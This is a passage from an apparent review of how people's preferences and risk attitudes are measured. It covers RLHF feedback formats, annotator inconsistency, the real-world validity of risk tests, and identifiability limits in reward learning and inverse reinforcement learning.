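A developer who evaluated the systems with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make better training data, because training on comparisons led by almost six points. When the systems were evaluated with ratings, that lead disappeared and training on ratings had a tiny advantage. The evidence supports the loss of the lead better than it supports a reversal, because the advantage for ratings is smaller than the margin of error, which is about four points for a win rate based on 553 judgements.

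Some later research has used language models as judges instead of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote losing replies to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten replies then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two replies directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. In another experiment, where all the replies followed their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores were tied 85–93% of the time, while direct comparisons produced ties only 2–7% of the time.

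This suggests that separate scores are less sensitive to style, but that may be partly because they miss real differences between replies. If two replies usually get the same score, irrelevant features will rarely change which one wins. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that language models' scores often tie even when the dataset marks one reply as preferred. It also reports that when a model scored the same reply ten times, at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most common one.

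### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model. Researchers usually change the model when the two don't match. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then said which path they preferred in pairs of short paths.

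Under these rules, there is more than one way to compare two unfinished journeys. Suppose each journey has lasted three moves. On the first, the vehicle collects two coins but ends up five moves from its destination. On the second, it collects no coins but ends up one move away. The first has earned −1 point so far and the second −3, so the first looks better. But if the vehicle now drives straight to its destination, it will finish with 44 points on the first journey and 46 on the second.

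The most common preference model for such tasks assumes that people compare the points earned so far (the partial return), so it predicts that they will prefer the coins. Another model assumes that they compare regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, and predicts a preference for the more direct path.

When the screen showed each path's partial return, participants' choices fitted the partial-return model better than a control group's choices did. Showing each path's regret likewise made choices fit the regret model better. Teaching people to work out one of these quantities themselves also made their choices fit the corresponding model better, although each group had only ten people.

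In a second game with a different setting and rewards, the training still moved people's choices towards partial return, but not towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar game, and the participants who learned it did report more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question helped only with some preference models in some settings.

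Within each experiment, everyone learned the same rules for scoring points, so the differences between the groups came from how people turned a goal into an answer, not from different goals. Two people with the same values could therefore give a preference model conflicting answers because they understood the question differently.

Training people can reduce this kind of conflict, but a better fit does not guarantee that the model has learned what they want. Participants trained on partial return made choices that fitted the partial-return model better, yet the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could detect this because they had set the goal themselves. Developers who ask people about their own values cannot make this check, and they could end up teaching people to leave out considerations that the model cannot represent.

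### Do the answers record preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more fundamentally that some of the feedback developers use to train AI systems does not reflect any preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

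Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between non-attitudes, constructed preferences that people form while answering, and measurement artefacts caused by problems such as misreading the task. Genuine preferences should stay the same when researchers repeat a question later, reword it or reorder the options, and should fit the person's answers to related questions. These checks can miss differences in interpretation, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean supportive can both pass every test.

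The paper is mainly an argument, but it also includes a small survey and new analyses of two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, and 36% of the ratings of similar requests differed by that much.

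Some of those requests were similar but not equivalent, so people could reasonably rate them differently. But even for three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same exchange. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They looked only at inconsistent answers, so these percentages can't be applied to feedback as a whole.

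The classification also depends heavily on the content of the exchange. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and the researchers classed this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They report that all inconsistent answers about generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from how they defined the category.

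Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent people affect the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority view of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient, rather than cancelling out. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the upper limit of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

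These analyses show that many people give unstable ratings, but they don't show that those people have no preferences. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, an annotator who chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning. Researchers could also test whether her answers predict anything else she does, since a non-attitude should not.

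## Does a measured risk attitude predict decisions outside the test?

If people's answers about risk reflect a lasting attitude, they should help predict how those people save, work and insure themselves. These decisions often involve thousands of dollars, while most tests pay small sums or ask people to imagine larger ones.

### Real and imaginary stakes

When Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs on their price list, people became more cautious only if the larger sums were real rather than hypothetical. The table shows the average number of safe choices out of ten.

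| Payoffs | Imaginary | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($0.10 to $3.85) | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times larger | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times larger | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Holt and Laury had 93 people choose between gambles for both hypothetical and real money, with payoffs 20 times the base level. With real money, 44 of them made more safe choices, 7 made fewer and 42 made the same number.

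Other economists objected that the large real payoffs always came after an easier round, so practice could have caused part of the increase. Holt and Laury then ran a new experiment in which separate groups of students each completed a single list. At the original payoffs, students made an average of 5.7 safe choices for real money and 5.6 for imaginary money. At 20 times those payoffs, they made 6.7 and 5.7. The extra safe choice for real money raises the implied r by roughly 0.27.

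The results for small sums fit those of a later project by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentivization in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* reports no systematic difference between real and imaginary stakes when private investors, professional investors and students did four tasks with prizes of up to €60. Real money made a clear difference only on Holt and Laury's list, where professionals and students became slightly more cautious. Questions with imaginary stakes therefore seem adequate for small sums, but they may make people look bolder than they are when the sums are large.

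It might seem possible to measure attitudes with affordable prizes and then extrapolate. To describe how caution grew with the real payoffs, Holt and Laury fitted a utility curve on which relative risk aversion depends on the payoff x in dollars:

relative risk aversion = 0.269 + 0.0212 × x^0.731

This gives 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180, and the curve closely matches average choices for payoffs up to $346.50. Beyond that range, its predictions soon become implausible. Someone following the curve would accept about $5,330 in place of a coin toss for $5,000 or $10,000, which is worth $7,500 on average. A researcher studying pensions must therefore either extrapolate from small gambles for real money or rely on people's answers about large hypothetical ones.

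### Self-ratings and reported behaviour

The best-known evidence for self-ratings comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel. In 2004, 22,019 adults rated their willingness to take risks in general and in driving, financial matters, sport and leisure, health, and career. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) compared these ratings with one another and with what people reported about their lives.

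Ratings for different areas typically correlated at about 0.5. The general rating was significantly related to all four behaviours Dohmen and colleagues examined: holding shares, being self-employed, playing sport and smoking. The rating for a particular area was the best predictor of behaviour in that area, as the health rating was for smoking, but it predicted behaviour in other areas less well.

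To check the general rating against real choices, interviewers visited another 450 adults at home. More than 20 minutes after giving their rating, these people made a series of choices between a coin toss for €300 or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from €0 to €190. Each had a one-in-seven chance of being paid the outcome of one choice. People with higher ratings required larger sure amounts to give up the coin toss, even after Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income and many other characteristics.

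However, the correlation is weak, at about 0.25. If someone's rating is one standard deviation above average, our best guess is that the smallest sum she will accept is only a quarter of a standard deviation above average.

A measured risk attitude can be significantly related to people's decisions and still predict them poorly. In a sample of 22,019 people, a correlation of 0.013 is significant at the usual 5% threshold, although it explains only about 0.02% of the variance. A bank could use a rating that is significantly related to share ownership to compare large groups of customers, but the rating may tell it almost nothing about an individual customer.

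### Comparing answers with official records

People who see themselves as daring may exaggerate both their willingness to take risks and the risks they have taken. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by using official records of savings, investments, debt and employment. They linked the records to the answers of 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people, who completed two online surveys in May and June 2020.

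Participants rated their willingness to take risks in general and in three areas of life. They also completed three kinds of price list and a set of time budgets in which some of the later payments were uncertain. One participant in five received money for a decision in one task, with possible earnings of up to €186. The surveys repeated all but one of the measures, so Bokern and colleagues could use Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's method to correct most of their results for random error.

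The table shows how behaviour differs when willingness to take risks is one standard deviation higher. The first three rows are in percentage points and come from the records. The last two are in standard deviations and come from people's own reports of how closely they followed advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. All figures adjust for income, wealth and personal characteristics.

| Behaviour | Paid tasks | General self-rating | Self-rating for the relevant area |
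|---|---|---|---|
| Has investments | 1 to 2 | 5 | 11 (finance) |
| Has debts, excluding mortgages and student loans | −1 to 1 | 6 | 4 (finance) |
| Is self-employed | 1 to 2 | 8 | 12 (career) |
| Kept a distance from others | −0.14 to −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.29 (health) |
| Washed hands | −0.12 to 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.26 (health) |

The self-ratings predicted the financial and employment records much better than the paid tasks did. The rating for the relevant area was usually the best predictor, as in Germany, but the general rating was more strongly related to debt and savings. People one standard deviation more willing to take risks in general had about 20% less in savings.

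These effects matter for groups. About 30% of participants had investments, but the expected share is 41% among people one standard deviation above the average financial rating and 19% among people one standard deviation below it. For a single person at either level, the best guess is still "no investments". Even someone whose true willingness to take financial risks was 9 out of 10 would have only about an even chance of having investments.

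The comparison is also not strictly a prediction, because the records describe people's finances and jobs on 1 January 2020, several months before the surveys. Someone who owns shares may rate herself as willing to take financial risks because she remembers buying them. Her rating may then summarise her past decisions without showing how she would make a new one.

Correcting for random error raised the correlations between the three kinds of price list from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88, so the lists largely measured the same thing. But what they measured was only weakly related to people's finances or jobs, so random error doesn't explain why the paid tasks predicted these so poorly.

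Confusion may explain part of the failure. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who passed every comprehension check and gave the instructions the top rating for clarity. In this group, people who took one standard deviation more risk in the tasks were 2 to 10 percentage points more likely to have investments, compared with 7 points for the general self-rating and 13 for the financial one. The best price list did about as well as the general question.

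Bokern and colleagues still conclude that understanding the tasks makes little difference overall, because it did not much improve the tasks' predictions of other kinds of behaviour. The result for investments is also uncertain, because the margin of error for the best list was about eight points either way and the listed adjustments do not include income or wealth.

The correlations may also be weak because the prizes were too small to engage the concerns that govern major decisions. All the paid tasks were significantly related to social distancing, where each decision has fairly minor consequences. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real stakes grew, which makes this explanation plausible. But that finding alone can't explain weak correlations, because if everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the boldest people in the tasks would still be the boldest investors.

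### Other evidence on paid tasks

Self-ratings don't always predict better than tasks. Bokern and colleagues describe an experiment by Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) that compared an investment task, a choice among ordered gambles, two price-list methods and two self-ratings in a representative Dutch sample of 1,122 people. Most methods were related to behaviour in other laboratory tasks involving risk, and simpler methods did better than complicated ones. However, no method, including the self-ratings, was significantly related to any of six kinds of self-reported financial or occupational behaviour.

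This result conflicts less with the larger surveys than it first appears to. Charness, Garcia and colleagues divided their participants among the methods, which made weak links hard to detect. A small sample can miss a link of the size that Dohmen and colleagues found, although a very large sample can make such a link look more useful than it is. The experiment's more informative result is that a task can predict what someone does in another laboratory game without predicting how she manages her money.

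In their review, Mata and colleagues found few studies that compared measured risk attitudes with objective outcomes. The available evidence did not show that paid tasks predicted these outcomes better than self-reports. Self-descriptions and descriptions by others helped predict drug use and financial security even after researchers adjusted for intelligence or social background. Some of these studies measured related traits instead of risk attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about the usual 0-to-10 question.

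The review also shows why tasks might predict distant events poorly. A person's choices between lotteries correlate at only about 0.2 with their choices five years later, compared with about 0.5 for self-ratings. Task results that hardly predict the same person's results five years later are unlikely to help much in predicting which pension that person will choose then.

One remedy is to average many observations. Crosetto's *External Validity of Risk Elicitation* describes a study that tracks people's risky activities every day for 14 days. On seven occasions, the same people complete Holt and Laury's price list, the bomb task, the investment task and a price list that measures loss aversion. They also repeatedly fill in two risk questionnaires. Crosetto expects the tasks to predict behaviour much better as the number of days and repetitions grows.

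Repeating the tasks may not help much, because it removes only random error. Bokern and colleagues had already corrected most of their tasks for random error, and the tasks' links with financial records were still close to zero. Averaging behaviour over 14 days may help more, because a single day may include an unusual risk or none at all. Crosetto's design could therefore help most with small daily risks, which a single record or report captures poorly.

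### Insurance and employee benefits

Insurance customers reveal something about their risk attitudes when they choose how much of a loss to cover themselves. Suppose a driver can pay $50 more a year to cut her deductible, the part of any claim that she pays herself, from $1,000 to $500. If she has a 5% chance of making a claim each year, the lower deductible saves her an average of $25 a year. Paying $50 for it suggests that she is risk-averse, and an economist can work out which values of r would make that choice worthwhile.

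In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether one level of risk aversion could explain the deductibles a household chose for both its car and home insurance. They found that it could not, as many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

The levels therefore did not carry over, although the households that were most cautious about their cars could still have been the most cautious about their homes. The test also assumes that people know how likely they are to make a claim. If a family overestimates the chance of a burglary, it will buy more home insurance than its risk attitude justifies, and the economist will infer an r that is too high.

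*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence on whether people who take more risk than others in one decision also do so in another. It examines six choices that employees of one company made about their benefits: five kinds of insurance and the investment of their retirement savings. Employees who chose more generous cover in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others. The link between insurance and investment choices was considerably weaker.

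An employee's rank in risk aversion on one insurance decision thus predicted her rank on other insurance decisions fairly well, and her rank in investing less well. Levels of risk aversion were less consistent. In Einav and colleagues' model, a single risk attitude could explain all six decisions for at most about 30% of employees. An employer could use an employee's dental cover to improve its guess about her disability cover, but it would usually make mistakes if it calculated her r from one plan and used it to choose the rest.

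In *Predicting insurance demand from risk attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2022) measured people's risk attitudes in an experiment, including the curvature of their utility and how they weighed losses and probabilities. They put the results into standard models, such as expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, and compared the models' predictions with the same people's insurance choices.

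Some of the measured attitudes were correlated with the insurance choices, so the two ranked people somewhat similarly. But the models predicted the choices themselves poorly, often less accurately than random guesses. People responded less to price than the models implied, and when the probability of a loss changed, their choices moved in the opposite direction from what the models implied.

A measured r can give an exact prediction, but the prediction depends on how much wealth we assume the person considers. Suppose a woman with r = 0.5 owns $10,000 and has a 5% chance of losing $5,000, so her expected loss is $250. Without insurance, her average square root of wealth is 98.54, the same as if she had about $9,709 for certain. Expected utility theory therefore predicts that she will buy full insurance for $290 but refuse it at $291. If she owns $100,000, the most she will pay falls to $253.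 A price list measures r but not whether she thinks about her total wealth, her bank balance or only the sum at risk, so two researchers could use the same measurement and make different predictions.

### Questionnaires for investors and pension members

Financial firms often have to measure risk attitudes whether or not the methods work well. Under the European MiFID II rules, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's risk tolerance, finances, ability to bear losses, and knowledge and experience. Similar duties can apply to funds that invest for their members, as the Dutch pension funds' surveys show.

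Most firms use simple questions to assess clients' risk attitudes. Mata and colleagues note that banks and insurers have shown little interest in using choices between gambles to recommend products, perhaps because such tasks predict real decisions so poorly. SAFE reports that the simple methods most banks use match "quite well" with clients' own accounts of whether they own shares and how much of their money is in them.

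A close match between clients' questionnaire scores and their portfolios is weaker support for the questionnaires than it sounds. A client may call herself a bold investor because she already owns shares, and she may own them because the same bank once recommended them. The match would then show that the questionnaire describes her current portfolio, but not that the portfolio suits her. To test the advice, the bank would need to follow new clients and check, for example, whether those with high scores were less likely to panic and sell when prices fell.

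An adviser also needs a level, and a self-rating provides only a rank, so the firm must decide which scores go with which portfolios. A value of r seems to solve this problem, because a standard formula by the economist Robert Merton converts it into a portfolio:

share of wealth in risky assets = expected extra return / (r × variance of the return)

Suppose shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 18 points and so a variance of 0.0324. Using the Dutch construction workers' median r of 5.55 from the five successive choices, a pension fund would put 22% of their wealth in shares. Using their median of 3.11 from the choice among four pensions, it would put 40% in shares, and using the 0.23 from their time budgets, it would borrow to invest more than five times their wealth. The fund could dismiss the last figure on the grounds that the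 time budgets don't measure willingness to take risks. But the first two methods both used uncertain pensions and ranked the members fairly similarly, and the fund would still hold almost twice as much in shares under the second as under the first.

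## Why can a preference model fit one format and fail in another?

The pension fund's two methods may have given different values of r because an answer depends on what a person prefers and also on how she turns that preference into an answer, which may change with the format:

answer = response rule(preference, question) + noise

The response rule describes how people produce answers in one format. When choosing, they might simply pick the option they prefer. When setting prices, they might give extra weight to the dollar amounts, as contingent weighting implies. Averaging many answers from the same format cancels out noise but doesn't remove the effect of the response rule.

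Data from one format show only the combined effect of the preference and the response rule. This is enough to predict more answers in the same format. To predict answers in a new format, we must also assume that the preference is the same in both formats and know the new format's response rule.

### Two answers and three unknowns

Suppose a woman's price list gives an r of 0.5, which implies a certainty equivalent of $25 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. When a researcher asks her to price that gamble, she says $45, which implies an r of about 0.13. She then gets a choice between the gamble and a sure $35, and leaves the decision to an AI assistant. The assistant will take the $35 if it uses the first estimate and the gamble if it uses the second.

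More data from either format would make both numbers more precise but would not show which is right. Each row of this table fits her answers perfectly.

| Her real value for the gamble | Real r | Effect of choosing | Effect of pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.50 | none | adds $20 |
| $35 | 0.34 | subtracts $10 | adds $10 |
| $45 | 0.13 | subtracts $20 | none |

Her two answers aren't enough to work out three unknowns (her real value and a bias for each format). A third format would add another answer but also another bias. She may also have no single real value, if people construct their preferences when asked.

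Letting her decide about the $35 herself would not help, because her decision would be another choice, with whatever bias choices have. She might even turn down the money, although the price list predicts that she would take it. The choices in Holt and Laury's list are between two gambles, and in the Vienna experiment r was about 0.5 lower when one option was a sure amount. A drop of that size would make her risk neutral, and she would take the gamble.

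### Why rankings say nothing about risk

Suppose two people rank three holidays in the same order. From worst to best, the holidays have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the first person and 0, 0.9 and 1 for the second. We offer each person a choice between the middle holiday for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best holiday and a 30% chance of the worst. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 for both, so the first person takes it and the second chooses the middle holiday. We couldn't predict this difference from their rankings, however many times they ranked the holidays.

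*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for tasks with many steps. A reward function scores each step, and people compare whole sequences of steps by their total score. Even unlimited error-free comparisons may reveal only the order of the sequences, which is not enough to choose well when the results of actions are uncertain. If people instead compare lotteries over sequences and follow expected utility theory, their answers determine the total scores except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

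Comparisons that contain errors can reveal more than error-free ones, because the Bradley-Terry rule estimates the gap between two options' scores from how consistently people prefer one to the other. Suppose someone picks the middle holiday over the worst 99% of the time, and the best over the middle 62% of the time. The gaps are 4.6 and 0.5 points. If we rescale the scores so that the worst holiday gets 0 and the best gets 1, the middle one gets 0.9. If both percentages were 73%, it would get 0.5.

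A system that maximises the expected score will treat this spacing as a risk attitude. With the first set of scores, it will give up the middle holiday only for a better than 90% chance of the best one, but with the second, it will accept any chance above 50%. But nobody asked the person about a gamble. She may have picked the best holiday only 62% of the time because the two descriptions were hard to compare, which is not evidence about the risks she would accept.

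The scores have the right spacing only if the chance of an error depends on the difference in value exactly as the logistic formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues point out that other kinds of noise may not reveal the spacing at all. The method fails with money because almost everyone picks $100 over $50 and $50 over nothing every time. A model can fit these answers with any two large gaps between the scores, so the ratio between the gaps is arbitrary.

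### Inferring preferences from irrational behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot also learn the response rule from behaviour without further assumptions. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a reward function from how someone acts. They call the response rule a "planner", and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

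Even if we knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, we could make any reward function fit their behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. At least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

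- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- She values every action she takes for its own sake, so she never makes a mistake.
- She dislikes every action she takes and always picks the worst one available.

Every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple and reverses both the reward function and the planner. For the price list, the opposite is that the woman wants as little money as possible and always picks the option she likes less.

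These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few basic operations take little code. The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. A sensible explanation has to specify how large every bias is and why its size varies, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to say what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's choices and got different answers about what was rational. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

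Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which preferences and mistakes are plausible, and that we can't get these from observation alone. They don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about whether someone else has acted irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For the woman with two values for one gamble, one such assumption would be that choices are more trustworthy than prices, which would settle what to do about the $35.

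### How wrong can the response rule be?

In practice, researchers assume a particular response rule. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong the usual assumptions can be before a computer learns the wrong reward function. They suppose the computer has unlimited data and ask whether the reward function it learns would lead to the same decisions as the true one.

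The strictest common assumption is that people always act optimally, which allows for no error. Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule to any number of options, is less strict. To find only the best course of action in the same environment, we need people to take the best action more often than any other and every action at least occasionally. To rank all possible courses of action, we need their errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, except for the multiplier, which can be wrong.

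Preference reversals violate even the weaker condition. Suppose a man chooses the P bet over the $ bet 90% of the time but puts a higher price on the $ bet 90% of the time. If he has one preference between them, his usual answer in one format must be wrong. A Boltzmann model trained on that format would learn the wrong order, and more data would only make the error more certain.

Skalse and Abate apply a severe test, counting any difference in the resulting decisions as a failure. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they also measure the size of the errors. They use a distance between reward functions that is zero when two functions rank all courses of action the same way and never exceeds one. They conclude that a very slightly wrong response rule can lead to very large errors. This is a mathematical result, so it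 doesn't establish how large the errors usually are with real people's answers.

### Wrong patience, wrong odds and wrong options

A model can also fail because it is built on wrong assumptions about the person's discount rate (how much less she values later rewards) or the consequences of her actions. With either error, none of the usual response rules guarantees the right decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the same should be true of most other response rules.

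For example, suppose a risk-neutral man values money a year from now at 60% of its face value. He takes $100 today rather than $150 next year, because the later sum is worth only $90 to him. A model that assumes he values next year's rewards at 95% can fit this choice only if his utility curve bends so sharply that $150 is barely better than $100, which requires an r above about 0.87. The model would then wrongly predict that he is highly risk-averse when he gambles.

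Training a model on a single set of odds causes a different problem. Suppose the model learns from someone's behaviour that a coin toss is worth 5 points to her on average. A win might be worth 10 points and a loss nothing, both might be worth 5, or a loss might be worth 10 and a win nothing. All three explanations predict the same decisions while the odds stay even. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, however, the gamble would be worth 9, 5 or 1 points, respectively.

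Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data reveal only the average reward of each action, and the odds change in enough situations, the learned reward function can take almost any value in the new environment. The result requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, not only on the action. Data from several environments can help. In this example, learning that the gamble is worth 9 points at 90% odds would show that a win is worth 10 points and a loss is worth 0.

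A model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never notices the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated people showing robots how to cross a grid that contained lava. In one experiment, the best route avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long one that went through lava. The robot assumed that she had rejected the better route, learned the wrong preferences and performed badly.

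Such mistakes are not always harmful. With randomly generated sets of options, the median loss in performance was zero for every type of mistake. Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best option. In extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

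The same thing could happen with risk attitudes. If an employer offers only two pension funds, with 10% and 20% in shares, an employee who picks the second has taken as much risk as she could. A model that assumes she could have chosen any percentage up to 100% would class her as very cautious.

### Which questions reveal the most?

If rankings of sure outcomes reveal nothing about risk, decisions under uncertainty should be more useful for learning preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves this for decisions between two options, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. If the doctor always knew the diagnosis, she would treat only the patients who were having one, however bad she thought it was to miss a heart attack or treat someone needlessly. When she is unsure, the probability at which she starts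 to treat patients shows how she weighs one mistake against the other. If she treats patients only when the chance of a heart attack is at least 10%, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions we need to observe. To estimate the threshold to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

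ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases fall near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, we need about 740. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

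The method works even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence. If we know which evidence she uses, the formula is the same. If we don't, we generally need more decisions and an extra technical assumption.

However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that we know the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises her expected loss, and they leave prospect theory for later work. Suppose she treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%. A threshold of 10% then means that she thinks a missed heart attack is only four times as bad as a needless treatment. We can therefore infer her preferences from uncertain decisions only if we have the right model of how she makes them.

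Researchers can also use adaptive questioning, in which a computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. It picks the question likely to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences the most. This saves time when the preference model is right, but it can be counterproductive when the model is wrong.

Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount but gives a 5% chance a weight of 10% and an even chance a weight of 42%. A 5% chance of $100 is then worth $10 to her, and an even chance of $100 is worth $42. An expected utility model fitted only to her answers about long shots will estimate r at about −0.30 and predict that the even chance is worth $59 to her. Asking about a wider mix of gambles would give an estimate that fits neither gamble perfectly but predicts better overall.

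In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found this problem in simulations. They created 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and simulated people accepting or refusing them. They fitted expected utility theory to 100 answers, choosing the questions either adaptively or at random, and tested its predictions for all 200 gambles.

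When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions both eventually led to nearly the best possible predictions, and adaptive questions did so faster. When the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. This disadvantage was generally larger when expected utility theory fitted the simulated people less well.

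Telling the computer to expect noisier answers reduced the bias, because it then drew weaker conclusions from each one. But it also learns less from a limited number of answers when the model is right. Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding more exploratory questions to help cover gambles that the computer would otherwise neglect.

### Combining several formats

One possible remedy is to fit a single preference model to answers from several formats at once. Freedman and colleagues use a framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set. In a comparison the set has two options, while in a demonstration it contains every route the person could have shown. The computer then searches for the reward function that best explains all the feedback. A stated price could be treated as a choice from all the sums a person might name.

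Two sources of data narrow down a reward function more than either does alone, as long as neither contains all the information in the other. But Skalse and colleagues found that most sources from the same environment leave similar aspects of the reward function undetermined. Joint fitting also assumes that the same preference underlies every format and that the response rule for each format is correct. A model that treated both of the woman's answers as unbiased and weighted them equally would put the gamble's value at about $35. This would match neither answer and would predict that she is roughly indifferent between the gamble and the $35 she was offered.

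Giving each format its own response rule removes this conflict, but we then need another way to determine each format's bias. We could assume that one format has none, as Freeman and colleagues do when they treat single choices as the gold standard. Or we could measure the bias where we know the right answer, for example with Oprea's mirrors, and subtract it from people's answers about gambles. This would work only if the bias is the same when there is real risk. The correction would also have to vary with the type of gamble, as the data from O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest.

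The amount of noise is easier to estimate than the bias. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a person's utility curve and the size of her errors together, from her choices between lotteries alone. They allow any curve that always rises, never becomes too steep and never bends upwards, rather than assuming a particular formula, such as one with a constant r. They also assume that the errors follow a distribution that leads to the logistic formula.

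The last condition rules out risk seeking, so this method could only classify the student who took 65 boxes as risk neutral or risk averse. The method also allows only for random errors, so it treats a consistent bias as part of a person's preference.

A model can report every preference that fits the data instead of picking one. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, do this with cumulative prospect theory. They keep all the value curves and probability weights that fit a person's answers, then calculate how much cash would make a risky investment acceptable under the least favourable combination. Asking the person more questions narrows the set.

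The method relies on prospect theory's usual shapes for these curves. If a person's real preferences don't have those shapes, adaptive questions could narrow the range around the wrong curves. Chen and Liu also note that researchers doing this kind of work give little attention to random errors. A single careless answer could therefore rule out the person's true preferences.

The simplest range for the woman with two values for one gamble runs from $25 to $45. An assistant could safely choose the gamble over a sure $20 and a sure $50 over the gamble, but it couldn't use the range alone to choose between the gamble and a sure $35. If it always planned for the worst case, it would take the $35, because the gamble might be worth only $25 to her. That rule would make it cautious whenever it was unsure, even for someone who likes risk. The range also contains her true value only if the two formats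 don't err in the same direction. If both make her look bolder than she is, the gamble could be worth less than $25 to her.

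## Do models trained on one set of choices predict another?

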